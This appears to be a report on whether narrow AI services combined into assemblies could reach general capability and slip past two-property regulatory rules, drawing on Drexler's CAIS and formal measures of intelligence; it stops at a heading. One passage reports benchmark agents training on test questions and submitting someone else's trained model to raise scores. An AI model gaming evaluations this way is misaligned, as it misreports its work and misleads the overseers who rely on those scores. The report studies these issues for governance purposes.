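# Combining Narrow Autonomous AI Systems into General Capability

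## The two-property rule and the problem of assemblies

Researchers commonly classify AI systems as narrow or general. Developers design and train a narrow system for a particular job, such as predicting the shapes of proteins or driving a car, and it does nothing else. A general system handles a wide range of tasks, including some it wasn't trained for, and can learn new ones. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a loose name for AI that equals or surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work. Some proposals for regulating AI therefore reserve their strictest rules for systems that are general, highly capable and able to act on their own, and apply looser ones to any system that lacks at least one of these properties. But narrow systems can pass results to one another, and enough of them together might do what the strictest rules were meant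 to prevent in a single system.

In *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025), the physics professor Anthony Aguirre sets out a detailed rule of this kind. He argues that governments should stop the development of AGI and anything more powerful, while companies continue to build AI that remains a controllable tool. He proposes standard accounting for the computation used in AI, hard caps on that computation, a new liability regime and tiered safety standards. The liability regime and the safety standards both depend on how many of three properties a system has. Because a system with two of them avoids the strictest treatment, this report calls this scheme and others like it "two-property rules".

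### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre suggests reading the letters AGI as autonomy, generality and intelligence. He argues that only humans now combine all three to a high degree, and that the most acute risks of AI would come from machines that did the same. An appendix to the essay defines each property and gives examples.

A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks, or take complex actions that matter in the real world, without significant human oversight. It also counts as autonomous if someone could easily make it do these things. Self-driving vehicles, robots and financial trading bots are autonomous. Image classifiers are not, and neither is GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023.

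A strongly general system has a wide scope of application, performs tasks for which nobody deliberately trained it, and has a significant ability to learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies, as does MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and a range of video games without knowing their rules beforehand. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, does not qualify, and neither do self-driving vehicles or image generators. MuZero is a slightly awkward example because it only plays games, and elsewhere in the essay Aguirre classes superhuman players of Go and chess as narrow AI. It presumably qualifies because of its ability to learn rather than its breadth, although the definition requires both and a system can have one without the other.

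A model has strong intelligence if it performs at the level of a human expert on the tasks it does best. A narrow system needs to excel at only one task to meet this standard, while a general model must reach that level across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold, MuZero and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 meet the standard, but GPT-4 and Apple's voice assistant Siri do not.

A regulator would then count how many of the properties a system has. AlphaFold scores one, for intelligence, and GPT-4 scores one, for generality. A month before Aguirre's essay, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit with which he is affiliated, published a related version of the scheme that gave o3 a score of two because it was general and expert but not autonomous. A trading bot that beat every human trader would also score two, for autonomy and intelligence.

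### Who pays when something goes wrong

The first consequence of the count is legal liability. Ordinary accident law in the United States requires an injured person to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, but strict liability removes that requirement. According to the National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*, a bill now pending in New Jersey would make a chatbot provider liable for a user's injury even if the provider had taken all reasonable care.

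American law applies strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, of which blasting is the standard example. According to the legal summary reproduced in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*, one mark of such activities is a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm. Henson (2024) argues in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* that AI belongs in this category because its creators admit that they do not know what it can do.

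Joint and several liability determines how much each of several defendants can end up paying. According to Justia's *joint and several liability*, any one of them may have to pay the entire judgment. If three firms share the blame for a loss of nine million dollars and two are bankrupt, the victim can collect all nine million from the third, which may then try to recover something from the others. The Law Commission of Ontario points out that the rule applies only once the plaintiff has proved the case against a defendant, so it cannot create liability.

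Aguirre wants both rules to apply to anyone who creates or operates an AI system that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent. He argues that fault would be too hard to trace because AI systems are complex, nobody fully understands how they work, and many parties may have contributed to a dangerous one. He would also make executives and board members personally liable in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Aguirre expects that company leaders whose own money and liberty are at stake will not build full AGI until they can make it trustworthy.

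Everyone else can seek a safe harbour, which spares those who meet stated conditions from a stricter duty. One harbour is for "weak" systems, which are roughly below expert level at their intended tasks. Another is for narrow systems, which have a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks that their developers specifically designed and trained them for. A third is for "passive" systems, which can do very little without direct human involvement. Systems that use little computation can also qualify, as can systems with a guarantee of safety and control. Credible estimates are enough for the computation harbour. For the others, the developer must prepare a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that the risk is acceptably low, and an agency or accredited auditor must approve it.

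A developer inside the safe harbour still faces ordinary liability for negligence. The term "safe harbour" is also used for far more generous protections. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill that a state senator introduced in February, would exempt a frontier developer from liability for critical harms if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, unless it had caused the harms intentionally or recklessly.

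Aguirre counts a system as passive only if it would remain so "even under modest modification", but his definition of a narrow system has no such clause. A developer who claims the passive harbour must therefore consider what other people could easily turn the system into, while one who claims the narrow harbour need only point to the system's own fixed list of tasks.

### The five tiers

Liability applies after the damage is done, so for the longer run Aguirre proposes licensing. He expects the safe harbours to turn into lighter regulation as licensing takes effect. His risk tiers run from RT-0 to RT-4. The top tier depends on computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications a chip performs.

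| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with the national authority | Safety case that keeps the risk of major harm below an authorised level, plus independent audits, with approval wherever the model is in use |
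| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Advance approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees bounded risk and meets set specifications, among them controllability and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| RT-4 | Also above 10²⁷ FLOP in training or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in operation | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited on the same terms |

The two-property rule still restricts systems with two of the properties. A superhuman trading bot, for example, would fall in RT-2. Its developer would have to register it before training, make a safety case, have outside auditors test it with and without access to its inner workings, and obtain approval in every country of use. Aguirre writes that systems with two of the properties carry higher risk and "will require major efforts to manage". The Future of Life Institute is somewhat stricter, asking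 for safety audits of every one-property system and a mathematical proof that a three-property system meets its specifications.

Still, the rules are much stricter for three properties than for two. The developer must ask permission for the project instead of just registering it, and is liable for any harm instead of only harm caused by carelessness. Aguirre intends this difference, arguing that higher liability for more dangerous configurations gives developers an incentive to build safer ones.

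### Twelve narrow services

A hypothetical manufacturer runs on twelve AI systems. One forecasts demand and another designs products to meet it. The other ten find suppliers, bargain with them, place orders, schedule the factory, inspect goods, set prices, buy advertising, route deliveries, collect payments and manage cash. Each does its job better than any person and without supervision, but none can do any of the other jobs. The forecast goes to the design system, the design goes to the system that finds suppliers, and so on until the sales figures go back to the forecasting system.

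Taken individually, these are twelve RT-2 systems, and each developer could claim the safe harbour for narrow AI with an honest safety case. Together, however, they run a company, and "It could run a company" is one of Aguirre's descriptions of full AGI. He foresees composite systems whose parts are all far from AGI, on condition that people strictly control the whole, but his tier table doesn't specify whether the "AI" to be scored is the part or the whole. The Future of Life Institute counts the properties present "within a given AI system", but "system" could also mean either one.

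The liability rules have the same gap. If the twelve systems together cause a disaster, the victims would have to prove ordinary fault by showing that one of the developers, or the manufacturer that connected the systems, was careless. The manufacturer is the more likely target, since connecting twelve unsupervised systems without testing the result could well be negligent. But if every company took reasonable care with its own part, there may be no liability to which the joint and several rule could apply.

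A more recent proposal does not close the gap. In July 2026 the same institute published a model bill for American states, *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), which is not yet law anywhere. The bill drops the three properties and would make developers strictly, jointly and severally liable for catastrophes that "frontier" models cause. The developer must have directed a training run above a provisional 10²⁶ FLOP, and the model must be able to work in at least two domains of human cognition and to cause catastrophic harm, such as a hundred deaths or a billion dollars of property damage. The two-domain requirement is easy to meet, since a service that bargains with suppliers in English arguably uses both language and planning. But the bill excludes any model that serves a single, well-defined task in a constrained environment. It also exempts firms that merely "orchestrate"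 other developers' models, as well as suppliers of parts that are not highly capable "standing alone". The bill adds up the deaths that all of one developer's models cause over twelve months, but it does not consider the models' combined capabilities.

Each of the manufacturer's twelve systems is a component, meaning a single AI system treated as part of a larger arrangement. Together they form an assembly, a set of components whose outputs feed one another, whether somebody designed them to fit or a market or shared protocol joins them. Each is also an AI service, because it delivers bounded results for a task with bounded resources in bounded time. The term comes from Eric Drexler, who pictured general intelligence as a growing collection of such services. Nothing yet coordinates the twelve systems. Suppose the manufacturer adds a language model that accepts an instruction such as "bring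 out a cheaper version by spring", divides the work, assigns the parts to the other components and combines the results. That model is a controller. Adding it changes the example, because a controller that is a general model brings generality into the assembly, a property the twelve systems lack.

General models already exist in 2026, so a developer who wants generality can usually start from one instead of combining narrow systems. The problem of assemblies therefore matters most where a rule pushes developers towards narrow systems, as a two-property rule is designed to do.

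Whether such a rule would fail depends on three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether an assembly of narrow components can be general. The manufacturer's twelve services make and sell one line of goods very well, but if customers want something the design service cannot design, the business may stall where a general system would have learned the new trade. A thousand more services would cover far more trades, but it is unclear whether that would make the assembly general or only add to the list of trades it covers. If it did make the assembly general, a regulator could keep the three properties and apply them to the assembly.

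Aguirre's definition of autonomy requires only action without supervision, so an assembly can meet it without being an agent that acts on goals of its own. A general assembly might handle any request and then stop. It might also pursue a goal that no component aims at, such as the growth of the firm. Correcting one component may then achieve little, because the others will adjust around it, so anyone who wants control has to control the assembly as a whole.

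An assembly could do great harm without being general or an agent. Suppose many hospitals use purchasing services like the manufacturer's, and each service treats a rise in a drug's price as a sign of shortage and orders extra. The orders push the price up, the services order more, and patients go without the drug even though there was enough of it at the start. Nothing in this example has broad competence or a goal beyond keeping one hospital stocked, so a regulator who scored the whole assembly for autonomy, generality and intelligence would place it below the top tiers. Aguirre concedes a similar point about single systems in a footnote, where he writes that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive.

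## Covering many tasks and being generally intelligent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argues that a group of narrow systems could be general as long as it included a service for making new services. Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, wrote the report at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He calls his model comprehensive AI services (CAIS), and no single system in it has to be general.

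Drexler starts from human organisations. A chemical company needs organic chemistry, finance, mechanical engineering and customer relations, and different people learn and practise these in parallel because each field makes little use of the others. He expects AI to divide labour for the same reason. He pictures all possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks lie close together, and each service as a tile over the tasks it can perform. A broad service is a large tile, and a gap between tiles is a task that no service can yet do. The argument comes down to five premises:

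1. A computer can represent tasks and services as points in one space, with each service close to the tasks it performs well.
2. Given a new request, the computer can quickly find the nearest suitable service, even among millions.
3. Services can combine, so that narrow ones perform the parts of a broad job while others coordinate them.
4. A system is generally intelligent if it can develop and apply an indefinitely broad range of capabilities.
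5. When no service fits a task, a service that develops services can make one, and automated AI research can step in where that fails.

If all five hold, then, as Drexler puts it, "broad, extensible, integrated CAIS in itself constitutes general artificial intelligence".

### Matching requests to services

The points are vectors, or lists of numbers. For example, three numbers might record how far a task involves language, images and planning, each out of ten. Translating a family letter might be (9, 0, 1), translating a contract (9, 0, 2) and reading an X-ray (1, 9, 1). Cosine similarity, a common measure of closeness, is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. The letter and the contract score 0.99, while the letter and the X-ray score 0.12. Real systems learn their vectors from data and use tens to thousands of entries. With that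 many dimensions, two vectors that point in random directions almost always score close to zero, so a clearly higher score is unlikely to be due to chance.

Drexler suggests training the task vectors and service vectors together, so that the distance between a task and a service predicts how well the service would perform the task. Engineers had already used similar methods to match recipes with photographs of food and shoppers with products. The search is also fast enough to be practical. One method he cites finds a hundred near neighbours among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds on a single processor, and Alibaba used it to recommend products at a scale of billions of items and customers.

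It is less certain that a service close to a task will do it well. Letters and contracts are close together in the toy example, but a service that translates letters well could still translate a contract badly. Training can correct this if there are records of letter translators failing at contracts. No such records exist for a kind of task that nobody has tried, so its vector is a guess from the description. There is also always a nearest service, even if it is far from the request, so the system needs a way to detect when no service is close enough. For familiar tasks, though, the first two premises look sound.

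### A thousand parts and a billion combinations

The premise about combining services is ambiguous, because "covering many tasks" can mean several things. An assembly of services may perform every task on a list, perform combinations of those tasks as well, or learn tasks that were never on the list. Aguirre's definition of generality touches on all three.

Suppose an assembly has 1,000 services for 1,000 types of task. Many useful jobs consist of several tasks in order, such as designing a part, finding a supplier and scheduling production. If task types can repeat, there are a billion possible sequences of three tasks. Testing them all at a minute each would take about 1,900 years.

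Combining services can still take little work if every service can use the output of every other. A thousand services and a simple rule for passing results along will then supply all billion combinations of three services. Software engineers rely on something similar when they connect modules through fixed interfaces. But the tasks within a job often constrain each other. The manufacturer's design service may specify an alloy that no supplier can deliver before spring. If that service accepts only a sales forecast as input, the other services cannot send the problem back to it, and the three services will produce a design that nobody can make, even though each does its own task well. Someone has to change the design service or add another that weighs materials against delivery dates. If even one combination in a thousand has a problem like this, a million combinations have one.

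Drexler accepts that coordination is separate work. Managing a chemical plant overlaps little with chemistry or finance, and he would assign it to additional services that specialise in coordination. That is reasonable, but these services need a skill that none of the thousand may have, and they need it across a very large number of situations. So the premise holds for jobs that divide neatly into separate tasks, but for other jobs it depends on how wide a range of situations the coordinating service can handle.

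### Whether accumulated specialists are intelligent

Some researchers would not call such an assembly intelligent, however many combinations it covered. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. They use "emergence" to mean that the parts of a system organise themselves so that a much simpler description is enough, as when an engineer predicts the flow of water without tracking its molecules. A pocket calculator is capable because it contains efficient methods for many arithmetic problems, but it cannot draw an analogy between two of them or adapt one into something new. A gifted mathematician, they remark, is clearly not "just a vast assemblage of diverse calculators". For Krakauer and colleagues, intelligence means doing "more with less", or solving a broad range of problems with a few compact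 ideas, as physicists do when they apply the inverse square law to gravity, electric charge and sound.

Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, replies that this standard would disqualify most human thinking, though he reads the remark about calculators as a description of language models when it was about the mathematician. In experiments by Gick and Holyoak (1980), people tried to work out how to destroy a tumour when rays strong enough to destroy it would also damage healthy tissue. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Participants had already read a story about a general who captured a fortress by dividing his army and sending it along several roads at once, but in one version of the experiment only 3 of 15 found the solution without a hint.

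Expertise doesn't transfer well either. Neurologists do poorly on heart cases, and radiologists are no better than anyone else at finding Waldo in a crowded picture. When a new tax law replaced an old one, expert accountants had more trouble applying it than novices did. Kilov concludes that experts mostly accumulate special-purpose patterns, doing "more with more". He accepts that the inverse square law is a genuine case of doing more with less, but he thinks such cases are rare. He argues that if we call human experts intelligent, we should say the same of an "archipelago" of millions of specialised AI modules that share no unifying principles.

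Kilov is persuasive about how experts perform. His examples also show a risk in matching tasks to services by similarity, since a neurology service might well sit next to heart cases in the task space. But they reveal much less about how people learn. Drexler points out that we call a child intelligent for being able to learn and an expert for being able to perform. In AI, learning and performing can be separated, because a developer can finish training a system and release it as fixed software. The neurologist who misreads a heart case, by contrast, could retrain as a cardiologist. When Gick and Holyoak told participants in one sentence to use the story as a hint, everyone in one of the experiments solved the tumour problem. A fixed module might have needed new training to do the same. Krakauer and colleagues make a similar point, citing research in which people grasped a pattern within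 minutes from spoken instructions, while monkeys learn it only by laborious trial and error.

On the view of Krakauer and colleagues, a lookup table that correctly answered every question of up to a hundred characters would have enormous capability but no intelligence, because it compresses nothing. Nobody could build such a table, since 26 letters and a space give about 10¹⁴³ strings of that length, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Kilov has trouble excluding the table. He could answer that his modules recognise patterns and so handle cases that nobody listed, but he sets no minimum breadth for a module, and a module that handles a single case is just a table entry. The table also cannot change, so when somebody invents a new kind of product, either the answers about it are missing or the person who filled in the table had already worked them out.

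The other case is a university. No theory unites its departments of Greek, law and chemistry, so it looks like an archipelago. If intelligence requires a few compact ideas that apply across the whole, the university is less intelligent than some of its professors. That is an odd conclusion, since it can do far more than any of them, and Kilov's view fits better here. But universities also take up new subjects. When computers arrived, mathematicians and engineers learned to program, taught other people and founded departments. If fixed modules replaced the staff, each containing everything then known in its field, the university could still answer as many questions as before, but it would never open another department.

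This is a problem for Drexler too. The specialists in a human organisation can together cover more tasks than any one person, but each of them is a person who could learn another trade, so human organisations do not show that narrow parts are enough.

Still, his definition of general intelligence suits a rule about generality better than the stricter one does. An assembly that finds a dangerous design by brute force does as much harm as one that finds it elegantly, and Krakauer and colleagues themselves say that every elegant algorithm has a brute-force alternative. A regulator needs to know how far the assembly's abilities extend and whether they can grow, however this is measured.

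### The service that makes services

Drexler proposes two stages of growth. First, a metalearning system, which has learned how to learn, trains a service for the missing task on demand. He describes this system as a broad tile with a delay, since the first user has to pay for data and training. If that training fails, AI research systems search more widely through network designs, training methods and data sets. In a 2018 talk, Drexler said that automated systems already outperformed people at designing certain neural networks and choosing their training settings. He concedes in his report, however, that people still had to define what those systems searched through, and would for some time.

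*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents a "base" language model, which has learned to continue text but not to be a useful assistant, and asked them to raise its score on one test. Each agent had ten hours, one high-end graphics processor and internet access, but no starter code or training data. The experiment covered four base models and seven tests. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 trained a small Google model to write code. Its first attempt, on 203,000 examples, timed out. It then cut the set to 20,000, fixed a missing file and trained again on 30,000. The run finished after nine hours and twenty minutes, with the model solving 37% of the problems, up from none. The agent cost $4.62 to run and the processor about $30 at most, which gives a rough idea of what it costs to add a missing skill to a model.

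The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untouched base models and 51.1% for the versions their own developers had trained. But on function calling, which requires a model to issue exact commands to other software, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one Google model to score 89%, while Google's own version scored 67%. Rank and colleagues note that Google was training for general use, while the agent had a single target. That makes the higher score less impressive, but it is still the right test for Drexler's purposes because a gap in the task space is also a single target.

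Scores have since risen. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 36.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 39.0% for a system in which separate agents plan, build and criticise the training runs. The table shows that system's results, averaged over the four base models.

| Test | Base models (%) | After training by TrainExplorer (%) | Developers' own versions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 1.5 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
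| School mathematics | 20.4 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
| Coding | 12.8 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 30.9 | 43.3 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 34.7 | 70.2 |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 11.4 | 29.2 |

A service that makes services therefore exists for some gaps but works poorly for others. The tests also leave out much of the work that an entirely new task would require, because someone had already described each task and written a program to score it. The agents also started with models trained on a great deal of text. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* criticizes the 2019 report for neglecting such foundation models, which probably contributed much of the skill here. Rank and colleagues found that the base models' average score rose from 7.5% to 18.1% without further training when the prompt included a few worked examples.

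Scores can also mislead. Some agents in *PostTrainBench* trained on the test questions, and others downloaded a model that someone else had already trained and submitted it. The researchers used another language model to catch such cases, but a maker of services that aims for a high score may still deliver something that scores well and works badly. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that superintelligence across all domains does not follow from automated AI research. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people aim at it.

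### Whether the maker is narrow

Drexler's argument depends mostly on the premise that the assembly can make new services. Without it, the assembly is a collection of separate narrow systems that only human developers can add to. Whether narrow systems can become general by combining therefore depends largely on whether the system that makes new services is itself narrow.

A system that can train an AI service for whatever task comes along is not narrow, even though training services is one task, much as translating text is. The system acquires new skills but stores them in other systems, so it need not be able to do what its services do. For example, it could train a Greek translator without being able to translate Greek. A narrow system has a fixed and limited scope. This describes a system that trains only image classifiers, and an assembly that relies on it can add classifiers forever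 without gaining the ability to bargain with a supplier. Aguirre counts MuZero as general because it learns a range of games, and a system that can train a service for any task would learn a far wider range of things.

Drexler replies that the capacity to develop services is a pool of functions rather than a single thing. One service proposes products, another designs them, and others run tests or predict what people would approve of. Each of these might be narrow, and perhaps a large enough pool would be open-ended even if no service in it was. But this is the original claim, that narrow systems can combine into general capability, applied to the development of services, and it needs its own evidence. Human research teams can't provide that evidence because their members are general learners.

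Current AI systems do not provide it either. The agents that Rank and colleagues tested are general-purpose language models. *TrainExplorer* improved its score by dividing the work among specialised agents, reaching 39.0% compared with 31.7% for a single agent on the same underlying model, but that model, GLM-5.2, is itself general. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes practice tasks from which a language model could learn to do this kind of training. That might eventually produce a specialist maker, but it would have started out as a language model. None of these experiments tries to build an open-ended maker from narrow systems alone.

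This is mildly reassuring for a two-property rule. If the manufacturer adds a thirteenth service that can train any other, and lets it work unsupervised at an expert level, that service probably has all three properties by itself, and a regulator who scores systems one at a time would catch it. The case is harder if an outside firm makes the new services. Whenever the twelve services met a task that none of them could do, they could order a new narrow service from that firm, whose engineers or general model would train it. Every system the manufacturer ran would be narrow, but the collection would continue to gain new abilities.

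## Measuring how general an assembly is

Researchers have proposed several definitions of general intelligence precise enough to produce a score or grade. Most were designed for a single machine. A regulator who wanted to score an assembly would have to choose among these definitions, and the choice matters because adding specialists makes an assembly more general under some of them but not others.

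### Ten specialists and a router

Suppose an assembly has ten specialists, each in a different domain, such as law, chemistry or accounting. Each succeeds on 90% of tasks in its own domain and 5% of tasks in the other nine. On a test that draws equally from all ten domains, a specialist working alone averages (90 + 9 × 5) / 10 = 13.5%.

A router is a program that reads each task and sends it to one specialist. If it picks the right specialist for 80% of tasks and a wrong one for the rest, the assembly succeeds on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 73% of tasks. A router that picked at random would succeed on 13.5%, the same as the specialists' average, so the whole improvement comes from the routing.

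Many jobs require work in several domains in succession. If a job has three steps from three domains, and each step succeeds or fails independently of the others, the assembly completes 0.73³ of such jobs, or about 39%. For jobs with ten steps, the figure is 4%. Real steps are rarely independent. If the same jobs tend to fail at every step, the assembly could complete as many as 73% of three-step jobs, and if different jobs fail at each step, it could complete as few as 19%.

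A better router helps more than better specialists. If steps are independent, a router that was right 95% of the time would raise the three-step figure to 63%, while specialists that succeeded on 99% of their own tasks would raise it only to 52%. Neither change would help in an eleventh domain if it had no specialist and the existing ones succeeded on only 5% of its tasks. The same assembly therefore scores 73% on one-step tasks, 39% on three-step tasks and 5% in the new domain.

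### A weighted sum over environments

The most abstract definition comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and write it as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

Here π is the agent, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action given everything that has happened so far. An environment μ returns an observation and a reward after each action. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. E is the set of all environments whose total reward never exceeds 1 and whose probabilities a computer could calculate. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes ten more bits to describe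 counts about a thousandth as much.

The formula applies to an assembly without changes, because Legg and Hutter place no limits on the agent's internal workings. The ten specialists and their router count as one agent as long as they take in observations and return actions. But specialists score badly. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, an IBM computer that played only chess, below a very simple learner that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation and usually repeats it. The simple learner earns some reward in many simple environments, which have most of the weight in the formula.

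Law and chemistry presumably take long programs to describe, so ten specialists in such domains would add almost nothing to the sum. Adding more would barely help, because a thousand equally complex domains together weigh about as much as one domain that is ten bits simpler. This makes the measure poorly suited to regulation, since the environments in which an assembly could do serious harm are complicated. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also rejects the justification for the weights, which is Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the evidence.

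Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter offer the score as a definition rather than a test, and Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from it is "not straightforward".

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", adjusted for priors, experience and generalization difficulty. Priors are what the system knew at the start, and experience is the practice it has had. The scope is the set of tasks that the evaluator values and that the system could learn to do well enough.

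Generalization difficulty measures how far the final test departs from the training:

GD = H(Sol | TrainSol) / H(Sol).

H(Sol) is the length of the shortest program that does well enough on the final test. TrainSol is the shortest program that performs perfectly in training, and H(Sol | TrainSol) is the length of the shortest program that turns TrainSol into one that passes the test. If H(Sol) is 1,000 bits and H(Sol | TrainSol) is 300, the difficulty is 300/1,000, or 0.3. The difficulty is zero if TrainSol already passes the test.

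Chollet also distinguishes an intelligent system from the "skill programs" it produces. An algorithm that trains networks to play games is an intelligent system, while the finished network for one game is a skill program, a frozen version of what the system learned. Ten fixed specialists with a fixed router are skill programs too. Their 73% measures skill, and they have no intelligence in Chollet's sense because they acquire no new skills. If the router learned from its mistakes where to send each task, the assembly would acquire a little skill. Adding a service that could train an eleventh specialist would let it acquire much more.

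Chollet's definition therefore separates an assembly that covers a list of tasks from one that can add to the list. But the result depends heavily on what the evaluator counts as part of the assembly. If the manufacturer orders new services from an outside firm, its assembly is an intelligent system if the evaluator includes the firm, and a collection of skill programs otherwise. Chollet's emphasis on efficiency is also less useful for regulation, because a system that learns slowly can become as dangerous as one that learns quickly.

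### Generality without capability

A system can be broad without being good at anything hard. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) therefore measures generality and capability separately. Under its definition, an agent is fully general if it can do every task up to some level of difficulty, however low.

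They begin by giving each task a difficulty h, based for example on how many things one must remember to solve it. For each difficulty, ψ(h) is the share of tasks that the agent solves. They then calculate:

- capability, Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh, the area under the curve
- spread, S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh
- generality, Γ = 1/S

An agent that solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none harder has a capability of 5, a spread of zero and infinite generality. An agent that solves half the tasks at every difficulty from 0 to 10 also has a capability of 5, but its spread is 5 and its generality is 0.2.

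Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to 48 people and 12 computer systems that had to continue or complete series of letters. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions scored high on capability but were less general than most of the people, because they solved some hard series and failed easy ones with a different pattern.

One advantage of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' measure for assemblies is that its formulas need only one agent's results. Psychologists usually infer general intelligence from how test scores vary across a population, but the researchers point out that it is hard to say what population a collective belongs to.

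Suppose task difficulty runs from 0 to 10 and has no effect on the ten specialists' success rates. A lone specialist then has a capability of 1.35 and a generality of 0.29, while the assembly has a capability of 7.3 and a generality of 0.23. Strangely, routing has multiplied capability by more than five but made the system slightly less general. This happens because a lone specialist fails fairly consistently, whereas the assembly solves most tasks but still fails on 27% of the trivial ones. If the assembly solved every task up to difficulty 7.3 and none beyond, it would have the same capability and infinite generality.

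This kind of generality is closer to predictability than to breadth. It still matters because an assembly that randomly fails easy tasks and completes hard ones is difficult to supervise. But to measure it, a regulator would have to rate law, chemistry and accounting tasks on one scale of difficulty, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues leave a universal scale to future research.

### Grades and domain scores

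Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a simpler scheme in 2023, a grid with performance on one axis and generality on the other. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes their definition of generality as "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold". The thresholds compare the system with skilled adults. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives them as the 50th percentile for "Competent", the 90th for "Expert" and the 99th for "Virtuoso", while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. On this grid, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo is a Virtuoso narrow system.

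The grid has only two grades of generality. According to *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), a narrow system handles a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks", while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. So the ten specialists are narrow, and a thousand specialists with a fixed list of tasks arguably would be too. This agrees with Chollet, but a regulator using the grid would get no warning as an assembly grew from ten services to a thousand. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized the two-way split and proposed five levels based on the breadth of tasks mastered.

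It is also unclear whether an assembly should be compared with individuals or with organizations. An assembly that matches the median lawyer at law and the median chemist at chemistry outperforms almost every individual across both fields, but it may do no better than an ordinary company that employs one of each.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define an AGI as an AI that equals or surpasses an individual well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. They test for this by adapting human intelligence tests, using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of mental abilities that psychologists drew from more than a century of test results. They take ten domains from the theory, each worth ten points, and score GPT-4 and its 2025 successor, GPT-5.

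| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total (%) | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score can mislead. A system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia if it scored zero on long-term memory storage, so they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. They also warn about "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strength to cover for a missing ability. For example, developers give a model a very long text because it cannot store new memories, or attach a search tool because it does not recall facts reliably. Such arrangements can work well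 for a while, but the long text becomes unmanageable when a task produces days or weeks of material.

This warning is awkward to apply to an assembly, because its components cover for each other's missing abilities. Ten systems that were each perfect in a different domain and useless in the rest would score 10% apiece. Together they would score 100% if a router could send every question to the right one. In practice they would probably fall short, since many abilities depend on each other. Following a film, for instance, takes hearing, vision and working memory at the same time.

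Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a module that continually adjusted a model's internal settings could give it a real long-term memory, but they regard a search tool as hiding the lack of one. That distinction makes sense for researchers who want to know what a model is missing. A regulator should count the search tool too, because it affects what the assembly can do to the world. The regulator should then set tasks long enough to show whether the tool keeps working as a substitute for memory.

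A low total is not reassuring either. The manufacturer's twelve services could run the company and still score close to zero, since none of them can recall a story or judge which of two notes is higher. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are measuring human-level AI, not "economy-level AI". Some of their tests involve learning and adapting, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) classifies the breadth they measure as coverage of domains rather than transfer to new conditions.

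### The software around the model

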